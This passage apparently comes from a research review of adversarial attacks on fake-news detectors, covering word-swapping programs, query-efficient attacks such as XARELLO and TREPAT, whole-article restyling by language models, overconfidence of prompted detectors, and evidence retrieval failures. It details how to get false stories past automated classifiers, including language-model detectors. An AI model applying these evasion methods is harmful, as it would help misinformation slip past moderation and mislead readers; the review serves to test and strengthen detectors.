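| BAE | Words, which BERT replaces or inserts | 60% | 0.36 | 589 |
| TextFooler | Words, keeping the part of speech | 77% | 0.34 | 793 |
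| DeepWordBug | Letters | 33% | 0.25 | 391 |
| SememePSO | Words, exploring many versions at once | 40% | 0.19 | 309 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences, which it paraphrases | 82% | 0.00 | 12 |

SCPN changed more labels than all but one of the other programs, but its rewrites had an average semantic similarity of 0.09, so they kept little of the original meaning. It was also the only program that did not use the detector's scores to guide its edits. However, BODEGA's scoring formula would penalise even a good paraphrase, giving only 0.36 to one with a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4. BODEGA is therefore better suited to evaluating small edits than complete rewrites.

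DeepWordBug, by contrast, failed on two-thirds of the articles, but its successful rewrites changed less than 1% of the characters and had the highest semantic similarity to the originals, 0.78.

BERT-ATTACK also had the highest scores for fact-checking (0.57) and rumours (0.25). The genetic program did slightly better on propaganda (0.49 against 0.46), but it used 887 queries per sentence, compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK. Short texts generally took far fewer queries. For fact-checking, BERT-ATTACK needed 153 per claim.

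Rumour threads may have been harder to attack because they contain many posts, each with its own clues. BLEURT may also work poorly on tweets, which would lower the scores without making the detectors safer.

The researchers read 80 rewrites and found that meaning was easier to preserve in some tasks than in others. They accepted all 20 propaganda sentences and 19 of the 20 news articles, but only 15 of the 20 claims and 12 of the 20 rumour threads. News articles are repetitive, so one wrong word seldom changes the message. In 13 of them, the edits changed the meaning of only a few unimportant sentences. All 80 were top-scoring rewrites against the weakest detector, so typical ones probably preserve meaning less well.

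### Are larger models harder to fool?

The next table gives the highest BODEGA score any of the eight programs reached in a targeted attack, which counts only non-credible texts that the detector had caught. A higher score means the detector is more vulnerable.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
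| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The smallest model, the BiLSTM, was the easiest to fool. Among the other three, BERT was the most robust in every task except news. In fact-checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, even though Gemma was the more accurate detector (F1 score of 0.97 against 0.94). Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where attacks are likely.

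For full news articles, however, they found that Gemma 7B was clearly the hardest detector to fool. The best attack on it took 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT. BERT's advantage in the other tasks also shrinks when any label change counts as a success. The best attack in the propaganda task then scores 0.50 against BERT and 0.44 against Gemma 7B, and the two models are almost level on rumours. Fact-checking is the only task in which the larger model is clearly more vulnerable under both ways of counting.

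The experiment does not explain these differences, since the models differ in design and training as well as in size. A model with 7 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so its results are a poor basis for predicting how the largest models would do.

### Learning from earlier attempts

The eight programs in BODEGA start each text without using anything learned from earlier ones. A group that publishes false stories every day would learn which edits tend to work. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, a program built to imitate such a group.

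XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each action replaces one word, or piece of a word, with one of 20 candidates that BERT suggests for that position. The reward is how far the detector's score moves towards the other label, or 1 if the label changes. From these rewards, a neural network learns to predict which replacements will earn high rewards. After this practice phase, the network stops learning and XARELLO attacks new texts, starting with the replacements that have the highest predicted rewards.

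The paper calls this an adaptive attack because the program adapts to a detector's weak points. The paper does not test whether XARELLO can evade a new defence.

These are the results against BERT when any label change counts.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: score | BERT-ATTACK: queries | XARELLO: score | XARELLO: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.60 | 648 | 0.34 | 564 |
| Propaganda | 0.43 | 80 | 0.51 | 30 |
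| Fact-checking | 0.54 | 147 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 774 | 0.23 | 632 |

The gain in fact-checking comes mostly from practice. A version of XARELLO that had not practised scored 0.56 and needed 74 queries per claim. The practised version averaged seven, so many of its attacks would fit within the limit of ten queries that Bethany and colleagues set for a commercial service.

On news articles, practice made almost no difference to XARELLO's score against BERT, which was 0.340 before and 0.341 after. An article of 512 tokens has about 10,000 possible replacements, and XARELLO could make only five in a row while practising. It rarely changed the label, so it had few successes to learn from. It did better against Gemma 2B, where it nearly matched BERT-ATTACK's score on news with 374 queries to BERT-ATTACK's 943.

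These query counts exclude the queries XARELLO makes while practising. For fact-checking, it went through 3,200 claims 20 times, making 5 to 25 trial edits per claim on each pass, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. It then saves about 139 queries per claim compared with BERT-ATTACK, so it would have to attack at least 2,300 claims before the savings made up for the practice queries. A platform would probably notice that many trial submissions, so an attacker would have to practise on a private copy of the detector or learn more slowly from ordinary posts.

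The rewrites were often poor. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 propaganda sentences that XARELLO had successfully rewritten to evade BERT. It often replaced parts of words, turning "vocations" into "vassations", for example. It also replaced emotional words with bland ones, changing someone's "aggressive behaviour" to their "own behaviour". About half of these bland replacements were ungrammatical. Even a grammatical one may remove the loaded word that made the sentence propaganda, in which case the detector's new label would be correct.

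### Do the edited texts still work on people?

Automatic scores can't show whether readers would still understand and accept an edited text. The 2024 CheckThat! competition compared these scores with human judgement. Its six teams attacked three models in each of five tasks (BODEGA's four and COVID-19 misinformation). The models were a BiLSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on attacked texts to make it more robust. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and model. Four of the six teams beat BERT-ATTACK's 0.43, and the winner, OpenFact, reached 0.75.

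For the human test, Przybyła and colleagues took 100 successful rewrites from each team's fact-checking attacks on the RoBERTa model. Two people compared each rewrite with the original and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and a third person settled disagreements. The last column of the table estimates the share of attacked texts that got a new label but kept their meaning. It is the share of labels changed multiplied by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning.

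| Team | What it changed | Labels changed | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Letters or words | 68% | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Letters and spaces | 100% | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Letters | 50% | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | Words | 100% | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 100% | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |

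The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores come last when people judge whether the rewrites keep the original meaning. This is partly because BODEGA scores rise with the share of labels changed, but the BLEURT scores for similarity were also misleading. TextTrojaners averaged 0.84 for semantic similarity and MMU_NLP 0.78, yet people accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' rewrites and 96% of MMU_NLP's. TextTrojaners chose words that fitted the sentence without checking that they resembled the words they replaced. OpenFact's rewrites often changed times and places.

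The human test was strict. Judges had to count a changed name, place or year as a change of meaning, although a fact-checker might still call the claim false for the same reason. They also saw the differences highlighted. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered only fact-checking, where a single word can decide the verdict. OpenFact's edits to news articles, which scored between 0.83 and 0.91, may have preserved the story better, but nobody checked them this way.

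SINAI replaced letters with others that look almost the same, which explains why 99% of its rewrites kept their meaning. The judges were not asked whether the text looked suspicious. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers may turn away from a message with oddly shaped letters, and that their evaluation does not measure this.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy studied whether readers find altered text suspicious, but only for attacks that change individual words. They used nine programs, including BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler, to alter film and service reviews until a language model labelled positive reviews as negative or negative reviews as positive. They then showed original and altered reviews to 378 people.

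People correctly identified the opinion in 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The paper concludes that 28% of the altered texts failed to keep their meaning, but people also misjudged 11% of the originals, so the edits probably account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. People were right about 86% of the reviews altered by TextFooler but only 55% of those altered by BAE and by a program called CLARE, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenFact used CLARE in the fact-checking task, which fits the low rating its rewrites received there.

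People judged 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals to have been altered by a computer. When asked to point out the changed words in the reviews they suspected, they found 45% of those words. Unclear meaning seems to have raised suspicion more than bad grammar did. People suspected 87% of the altered reviews they found least clear and 26% of those they found very clear.

These figures may overstate how often newspaper readers would notice an edit. The participants knew that some of the texts had been altered and were looking for edits. The reviews also had at most 50 words, so each changed word made up a larger share of the text, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people became more suspicious as that share rose. The two edits to the Clinton article affected less than 1% of its words. BERT-ATTACK's successful rewrites of news articles in BODEGA changed about 3% of the characters,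 or roughly 15 words in a 500-word article. A reader might mistake a few odd word choices for careless editing, but 15 in one article would be harder to overlook.

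## What changes when a language model rewrites the whole article?

A language model can rewrite the whole article instead of swapping individual words. It can change the tone, sentence structure and framing together, and the result usually reads smoothly because the model fits each sentence to the ones around it.

The insulin story might originally open with "Bosses HIDE the truth: our hospital has NO insulin left!" A language model could rewrite this as "The regional hospital has run out of insulin and has not told the public." The accusation is the same, but the capitals, exclamation mark and angry tone are gone.

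A full rewrite changes many small signals at once, so it can lower a detector's score much more than a few word substitutions can. Suppose a detector adds 0.05 to a story's score for each of its 40 emotional words and 0.5 for its subject, and flags any story that scores above zero. The story scores 2.5. Replacing five emotional words with bland ones lowers the score to 2.25. A rewrite that removes all 40 and adds 20 phrases typical of newspapers, each worth −0.05, lowers it to −0.5, and the detector no longer flags the story.

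Limits on small edits don't fit an attack that rewrites the whole article. A certificate that covers every combination of synonyms does not cover a version with different sentences in a different order, and BODEGA's character similarity score penalises even faithful rewrites. Whether a rewrite is admissible then depends on whether it keeps the original's claims, which is harder to check automatically.

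The attacker also has less control over the content. A model may soften an accusation, drop a detail or add a source that does not exist. If it softens the insulin story until it is nearly true, the label "reliable" may be correct and the attack has failed. A model can also turn a true story into a false one, as in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024), where language models changed key facts in real medical articles but kept their style and length. The result is a different story, so it is not an admissible rewrite.

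### Imitating CNN and the National Enquirer

The simplest attack is to rewrite an article once and publish it without querying the detector. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) simulated this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* by having GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The articles came from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, a collection of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

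The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores, in percent, for five of the 13 detectors tested on the rewrites. A program that gave every article the same label would score 33.

| Detector | PolitiFact: before → after | GossipCop: before → after | LUN: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
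| SAFE, text only | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The largest drop was 38 points, for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. Later papers often repeat this figure, but it comes from a prompted model that was one of the weaker detectors before the attack. Among fine-tuned detectors, the largest drop was 32 points, also on LUN, and the drops on GossipCop were between 3 and 6 points.

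Detectors trained on LUN probably rely more on style than those trained on the other datasets. The satire, hoaxes and propaganda in LUN have distinctive styles, and the test articles come from websites that are missing from the training data. One LUN article falsely claims that cannabis oil cures cancer. RoBERTa flagged the original as fake but labelled two restyled versions real, although they made the same medical claim.

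These scores also reflect changes that a fake-news author could not make, because Wu and colleagues rewrote other publishers' real articles as well as the fake ones. They repeated the test with the *New York Times* in place of CNN and the *Sun*, a British tabloid, in place of the *National Enquirer*. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores on LUN.

| Style of the real articles | Fake articles in CNN's style | Fake articles in the *New York Times*'s style |
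|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| *The Sun* | 68.3 | 69.5 |

When the fake articles imitated the *New York Times* instead of CNN, RoBERTa's score on LUN changed by about one point. Changing the tabloid that the real articles imitated moved the score by 16 points, although the fake articles stayed the same. Much of RoBERTa's 30-point fall on LUN must therefore come from real articles that it mistook for fake. The choice of tabloid mattered less for RoBERTa on the other two collections, but it made a 20-point difference for LLaMA2-13B on PolitiFact.

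The full drop in the detector's performance matters to a platform that receives accurate news written in a tabloid style, or that faces an attacker who wants the detector to reject true stories. It is a poor estimate of how many false stories would get past the detector if they were rewritten in the style of CNN.

To check that rewriting preserved the content, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to extract the central claim from each version and judge whether the other version supported it. They concluded that the content was generally intact. But GPT-3.5 had also written the rewrites it was judging, and the check concerned rewrites made to train SheepDog, the paper's detector. Those rewrites were limited to 512 tokens, so much longer articles must have lost some detail.

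### Which tone gets a false story through?

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the tone of articles without imitating a particular publisher. They told a language model to write positive, negative and neutral versions of each article while keeping the facts the same. The detectors again had no influence on the rewriting.

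One attack is based on the idea that real news tends to be more positive and fake news more negative, so a language model rewrites real articles to be negative and fake ones to be positive. On PitiFact, this lowered the F1 score of a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 81.3 to 59.8 and SheepDog's from 89.9 to 78.4. The score of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a prompted model from 2024, fell only from 72.7 to 67.7.

They then gave all the articles the same tone and recorded which of LLaMA-3.1-8B's labels changed. Adding up those changes gives the number of articles the model flagged as fake in each version.

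| Version | PolitiFact: fake articles flagged, of 45 | PolitiFact: real articles flagged, of 45 | GossipCop: fake articles flagged, of 792 | GossipCop: real articles flagged, of 792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 0 | 267 | 159 |
| Neutral | 16 | 5 | 201 | 162 |
| Positive | 25 | 12 | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 30 | 13 | 505 | 431 |

Only rewriting in a neutral tone helped false stories evade detection. Rewriting in a positive or negative tone made LLaMA flag more of them as fake, along with many more real articles. The drop in LLaMA's score in the first test, which combined positive fake articles with negative real ones, therefore came from real articles being wrongly flagged.

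The totals understate how often a neutral rewrite worked on stories that the detector had caught. On GossipCop, 128 of the 267 flagged fake articles (48%) passed after rewriting, as did 10 of 22 (45%) on PolitiFact. Neutral rewriting also caused the detector to flag 62 fake articles on GossipCop and four on PolitiFact that it had previously passed. An author who knows that the original passes therefore has no reason to rewrite it.

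A second prompted model, Qwen2.5-7B, also tended to label neutral text as real. It correctly identified 22% of the neutral fake articles on PolitiFact and 4% on GossipCop, compared with 96% and 99% of the neutral real articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that these models associate a neutral tone with professional reporting.

They describe this as a general bias of current detectors, but their results for SheepDog show the opposite. It flagged 98% of the neutral fake articles on PolitiFact and 96% on GossipCop, but it also flagged 31% and 93% of the neutral real ones. An author who made the insulin story neutral might get it past one of the prompted models, but SheepDog would probably flag it, along with many real articles written the same way.

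Tahmasebi and colleagues also made positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles and then neutralised them all. LLaMA-3.1-8B's F1 scores on the three groups stayed within 2 points of its score on articles rewritten only once, in a neutral tone. The final tone therefore seems to matter more than the tone before neutralising.

To check whether the rewrites preserved meaning, one expert in misinformation compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewritten versions, ten for each tone. Any altered fact counted as a failure. All ten neutral versions passed, but three of the negative ones failed, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. This is better evidence than a language model's judgement, but ten articles per tone is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, a random ten would have about a 6% chance of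 including none of those.

The researchers also asked LLaMA-3.1-8B to judge the 30 pairs. Its agreement with the expert was 0.66 out of 1, and they concluded that the model could not yet replace a human judge.

### Does it matter which model does the rewriting?

Most of these experiments use one model to rewrite the articles, so the results may depend on that model. *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering* (Mehdiyev, 2026) compared three newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model used the same instruction to rewrite each of 1,000 fake articles once. The articles came from ISOT, a collection of US news from 2016 and 2017. The models had no access to the detectors.

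This is closer to what a fake-news author would do, because the real articles stayed unchanged. Mehdiyev tested two detectors that used TF-IDF word counts and two fine-tuned transformers on 906 fake articles and 906 real ones. The scores are F1 for the fake class.

| Detector | Original | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
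| Word counts, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

The real articles are the same in every column, so we can estimate from the F1 scores how many fake ones each detector caught. DeBERTa's score of 0.738 means it caught 58 to 60% of Claude's rewrites, compared with at least 97% of the originals. About 40% of those rewrites evaded it after a single attempt. The support vector machine still caught about 88% of GPT-4o's rewrites, the ones that lowered its score most.

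The most damaging rewriter depended on the detector. Claude did the most harm to DeBERTa but the least to the other three. Gemini had the largest effect on both RoBERTa and the logistic regression, though GPT-4o had almost as large an effect on the logistic regression. The paper's conclusion that each detector has a different worst model therefore isn't quite right.

Mehdiyev measured 20 style features to look for an explanation. All three models shortened the average sentence by 26 to 32%, used 22 to 29% fewer pronouns and removed about half of the exclamation marks. They also used 35 to 50% fewer words expressing certainty, such as "definitely". Only Gemini moved the average tone from slightly negative to about neutral, and Claude made it a little more negative.

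Claude's versions differed most from the originals on these measures, more than twice as much as Gemini's. But a larger change in style did not generally make an attack more effective, since Gemini's versions hurt three of the four detectors more than Claude's did. The paper attributes this to each detector relying on different features, which is plausible, but Mehdiyev did not test it by changing one feature at a time.

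The paper also warns that larger detectors are more vulnerable and calls DeBERTa the largest of the four, but by its own figures RoBERTa is larger, with 355 million parameters to DeBERTa's 304 million. Each detector was trained only once, so DeBERTa's weakness against Claude could partly be due to chance in that training run.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Gemini model decided by majority vote whether each version kept the false claim. They accepted at least 99% of the versions they judged from each rewriter. The 906 articles are those for which all three rewriters produced an accepted version. No person checked a sample, and two of the judges were also rewriters. In the CheckThat! competition, automatic scoring accepted many rewrites that people rejected, so the 99% figure may be too high.

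The work, which Mehdiyev presented at a national conference in Baku in June 2026, covers only one collection. The near-perfect scores on the originals suggest that the detectors may have learned to recognise the sources' styles. It is unclear from the paper whether the tested articles were absent from the training data. If the detectors were trained on some of them, the scores on the originals would be inflated, and rewriting would appear to do more damage than it did.

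The results at least show that testing a detector against one rewriting model is not enough. A platform that tested only Claude's rewrites would conclude that RoBERTa was fairly robust and miss its larger loss against Gemini's.

### Rewriting guided by the detector's score

An author who can see the detector's response can try more than one version. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, a program that combines a language model's rewriting with the search methods of word-swapping attacks. The paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

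TREPAT works in four steps:

1. It divides the article into sentences or long phrases, because small language models often leave out material when they rewrite longer passages.
2. A language model rewrites each piece.
3. The program compares the old and new wording and separates each rewrite into individual changes, such as replacing "is hiding" with "has not disclosed".
4. It applies the changes one at a time, submits each new version to the detector and keeps the five versions that have lowered the score most. It then adds further changes to those five.

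If the program runs out of changes, the language model rewrites the best version so far and the search continues. A simpler form of TREPAT inserts the rewritten pieces whole instead of separating them into small changes.

TREPAT is less drastic than asking a model for a new article. The full program discards any single change that affects more than a third of the text. In successful attacks on BERT, the news articles kept about 99% of their characters under the full program and 98% under the simpler one. TREPAT therefore shows how a language model can improve small edits, but it does not measure what repeatedly rewriting the whole article could achieve.

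Its main advantage is that it needs few queries. The researchers allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The table gives the share of all attacked texts whose BERT label changed, in either direction.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK without word ranking | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole pieces |
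|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 6% | 14% | 17% |
| Biased news | 709 | 0% | 11% | 19% | 30% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because ranking the words used up its 50 queries before it could make an edit. A version that chooses words at random succeeded on 11% of the articles. TREPAT did better still because each of its queries can test a whole new phrase or sentence.

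Inserting whole pieces changed more labels than making small changes, but it also altered the text more. For propaganda, the simpler program's successful rewrites had an average semantic similarity to the originals of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full program. For news, the averages were close, at 0.90 and 0.94.

The BiLSTM and the two Gemma models gave broadly similar results. One of the two forms of TREPAT had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and detector. TREPAT kept its lead over the older programs with limits of 100, 50 and even 10 queries, but at 250, a word-swapping program designed for unlimited queries moved ahead. The number of submissions a platform allows therefore affects which method works best.

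A larger rewriting model did not reliably help. Of the six models compared, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored best on news. The main tests used OLMo 7B, a model from 2024, because its development was more open. These results don't show how TREPAT would perform with a flagship model.

Of the rewriting styles tested with TREPAT, an informal one worked best on news, scoring 0.178, while a formal one scored 0.153. This seems to conflict with the finding that a neutral tone helps false stories evade detection. But TREPAT's score also counts reliable articles that the detector flags after rewriting, and an informal style could produce many of those. TREPAT was also tested on detectors trained on labelled examples, whereas Tahmasebi and colleagues found the effect of neutral tone in prompted models.

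Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the strongest older program for each task and detector. They saw 350 pairs, including 44 news articles, without knowing which program had written which version. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning to the original 75% of the time for news and 64 to 69% for the other tasks. They chose its language as more natural 59% of the time for news but only 40% for fact-checking.

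In one example that helps explain the preference, TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", while BERT-ATTACK changed the newspaper name *Guardian* to "forward". However, the linguists were choosing the better of two rewrites, so the percentages do not show how many of TREPAT's versions a fact-checker would accept as the same story. The linguists agreed on which version was closer in meaning 75% of the time.

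Language models also don't always rewrite text as asked. Przybyła and colleagues found that the models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that strayed too far from the original, so TREPAT had to discard most of these changes. Mehdiyev attributes some missing Gemini versions to the model refusing to rewrite strongly partisan articles.

TREPAT requires the detector's numerical score. The researchers chose this so that operators could use the program to test their own detectors, but outsiders, who normally see no scores, could not directly use it to attack those detectors.

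### When the detector is itself a language model

A prompted language model never learns from the labels of a particular news collection, so it might depend less on style. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested this in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, using three models from 2023 and 2024: LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They reused the GPT-3.5 rewrites by Wu and colleagues without rechecking their meaning.

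They measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy, a property called calibration. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 labels and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated. Singh and colleagues sorted the labels into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of articles in group i, and n is the total. An error of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every group. These are the results for LUN, with the figures for attacked articles averaged over the four combinations of publisher styles.

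| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: attacked | Accuracy: worst combination | ECE: original | ECE: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 87% | 49% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 53% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 51% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The detectors lost accuracy but remained confident. On LUN, their confidence stayed near 95% under attack, although about half of their labels were wrong. The same happened on PolitiFact and GossipCop, where the original accuracy was lower. In all nine combinations of detector and dataset, the worst attack pushed accuracy to between 31% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

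If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, a restyled fake article is unlikely to reach them when the detector is 95% confident that it is real. The platform could lower this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident cases.

Singh and colleagues traced the overconfidence by reading out the answer each model would have given after every layer of its network. On original articles, the answer emerged in the upper layers with too much confidence, and the final layers then lowered that confidence. On restyled articles, the final layers failed to do this, so the wrong answer kept its high confidence.

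The publisher-style tests again mixed real and fake articles. For LLaMA-3-8B on LUN, accuracy was about 37% when the real articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and 59% when they imitated the *Sun*. Accuracy below 50% on balanced data means that the style often led the model to the wrong label. Singh and colleagues do not report separate results for real and fake articles, so it is unclear how much of the error came from fake articles classified as real.

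They also compared rewrites of the training articles in four tones. Objective and neutral rewrites changed calibration error by only −0.03 to +0.10. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and reduced accuracy to 58–83% of its original level.

This need not contradict Tahmasebi and colleagues, who found the neutral tone the hardest for a similar model, because a neutral rewrite can help false stories pass without changing overall accuracy much. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 fake articles and 20 of 100 real ones, so 70% of its labels are right. After neutral rewriting, it flags 45 fake articles and 5 real ones. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 15 more false stories pass.

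Something like this may have happened in Singh and colleagues' test, although only separate figures for real and fake articles could confirm it. It would not fully explain the difference, because LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 74% to 62% in Tahmasebi and colleagues' test. The two studies also used different versions of LLaMA and different articles, which may explain part of the difference.

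The author of the insulin story needs a false article to look real, so the overall drop in the detector's accuracy is a poor guide to which rewrite would work. A sensational rewrite may lower accuracy the most because it makes real articles look fake. The counts for LLaMA-3.1-8B suggest that emotional language makes a false article less likely to pass as real.

Singh and colleagues offer another possible explanation for why sensational rewriting lowers the models' accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, and its sensational prose may be so uniform and unusual that the models would make more mistakes on any task. They propose testing this by asking the models to identify the topics of the same rewritten articles. If accuracy fell just as much, the problem would not be specific to judging whether news is true.

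## Does checking the article against evidence stop evasion?

Style attacks work on detectors that judge only an article's words, because tone and vocabulary directly affect the score. A detector that checks the article against evidence should be harder to mislead this way. For example, if a regional hospital's records show plenty of insulin, a story claiming a shortage there is false regardless of its style.

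Let C(x) be the claim that the detector extracts from article x, D the documents it retrieves for that claim, and V its verdict:

f(x) = V(C(x), D(C(x)))

Rewriting can still change the verdict, because two versions of the insulin story will usually produce differently worded claims. If every admissible rewrite x′ produced exactly the same claim, the detector would retrieve the same documents and reach the same verdict. When the wording differs, extraction, retrieval, selection and verdict can each go wrong. If each of these four steps handled 95% of reworded claims correctly and the failures were independent, the whole system would handle only 81% correctly.

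Evidence is most useful for recent events. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found that GPT-4o was nearly perfect on older claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, perhaps because its training data covered them. It did worse on recent claims, but giving it Google search results restored most of its accuracy. Some of those results may have contained a published verdict that the model could copy, and no such verdict will exist for the insulin story on its first day.

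### Extracting the claim

There is little evidence on how rewriting affects the first step, in which software has to find the claim in a full article. Bethany and colleagues attacked ready-made claims, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) also started with them, so neither study measures this step.

Chen and colleagues' detector uses the headline as its search query. If the insulin story's headline were "What a nurse saw on the night shift", the search would probably return articles about nursing rather than the hospital's statement about its supplies. An article can also imply a shortage without stating one, for example by describing an empty refrigerator and a cancelled delivery. A program that extracts one sentence at a time might check whether the delivery was cancelled but miss the implied accusation of a shortage.

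### Finding the right documents

A sparse retriever ranks documents by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the claim into a list of numbers, q, and each document into another list, d. It then ranks documents by cosine similarity, q · d / (|q| |d|), which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. A hybrid retriever combines the two rankings. The detector then reads only the top few documents.

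Because of this cut-off, a small drop in similarity can make a detector miss relevant evidence. Suppose the hospital's statement ranks third for the original claim and sixth for a reworded one. A detector that reads only the top five documents will miss it after the rewording, even if the statement's similarity to the claim has barely fallen.

Dense retrieval helps when a claim and its evidence use different words. Pavlíček and colleagues searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for evidence on 128 claims. Hybrid search found complete evidence for 109 claims, while sparse search found it for 86. Sparse search still led to slightly more correct verdicts on one of the two sets of claims, so missing evidence does not always change the verdict.

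Dense retrieval can also match a known falsehood to a very different version of it. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) stored 5,000 false headlines and had GPT-4o mini expand them, translate them into five languages or turn them into multiple-choice questions. Their detector combined dense retrieval with the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 8B. Using the embedding model that did best on expanded text, it flagged 95% to 99% of the altered headlines, but also wrongly flagged 5% to 13% of true headlines altered in the same ways.

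This test favoured the detector, because the database contained the original of every false headline and the rewriting model received no feedback from the detector. It shows that a platform can often recognise an old rumour in new wording. Matching doesn't work for a new story, such as one about a local hospital, because the database has no original to compare it with.

Names can also lead a retriever to the wrong evidence. In *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021), Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues tested a BERT model that selects five sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. They used FEVER, a collection of claims written from Wikipedia and labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. One false claim was that the actor Johnny Galecki "only acted in NBC shows". Three of the five sentences the model chose were about versions of *The Tonight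 Show*, an NBC programme.

False claims in FEVER are more likely than true ones to contain unrelated names. Among claims where the link between names could be checked, 77% of false claims and 58% of true ones had no direct relationship between the names. The researchers then created 1,102 false claims by replacing the second name in a true claim with another of the same kind. Recall of the right evidence was 69% on these claims, compared with 92% on the original collection. For 282 of the new claims, none of the five sentences retrieved as evidence was right. Adding similar claims to the training data halved that number to 141 and raised recall to 81%.

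Dong and colleagues made sure that the right Wikipedia pages were among the candidates, so a complete system would also make mistakes in finding those pages. However, replacing a name is not an admissible rewrite, because it changes the claim. An author could instead add an unrelated name to the insulin story and leave the accusation intact. The study did not test this, but a retriever that matches names would have a similar problem.

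### Are irrelevant documents ignored?

Using a cut-off assumes that documents below it would add nothing important, and that irrelevant documents above it do no harm because the model will ignore them. Both resemble the assumption that readers ignore irrelevant articles, except that here the software is supposed to ignore the irrelevant material.

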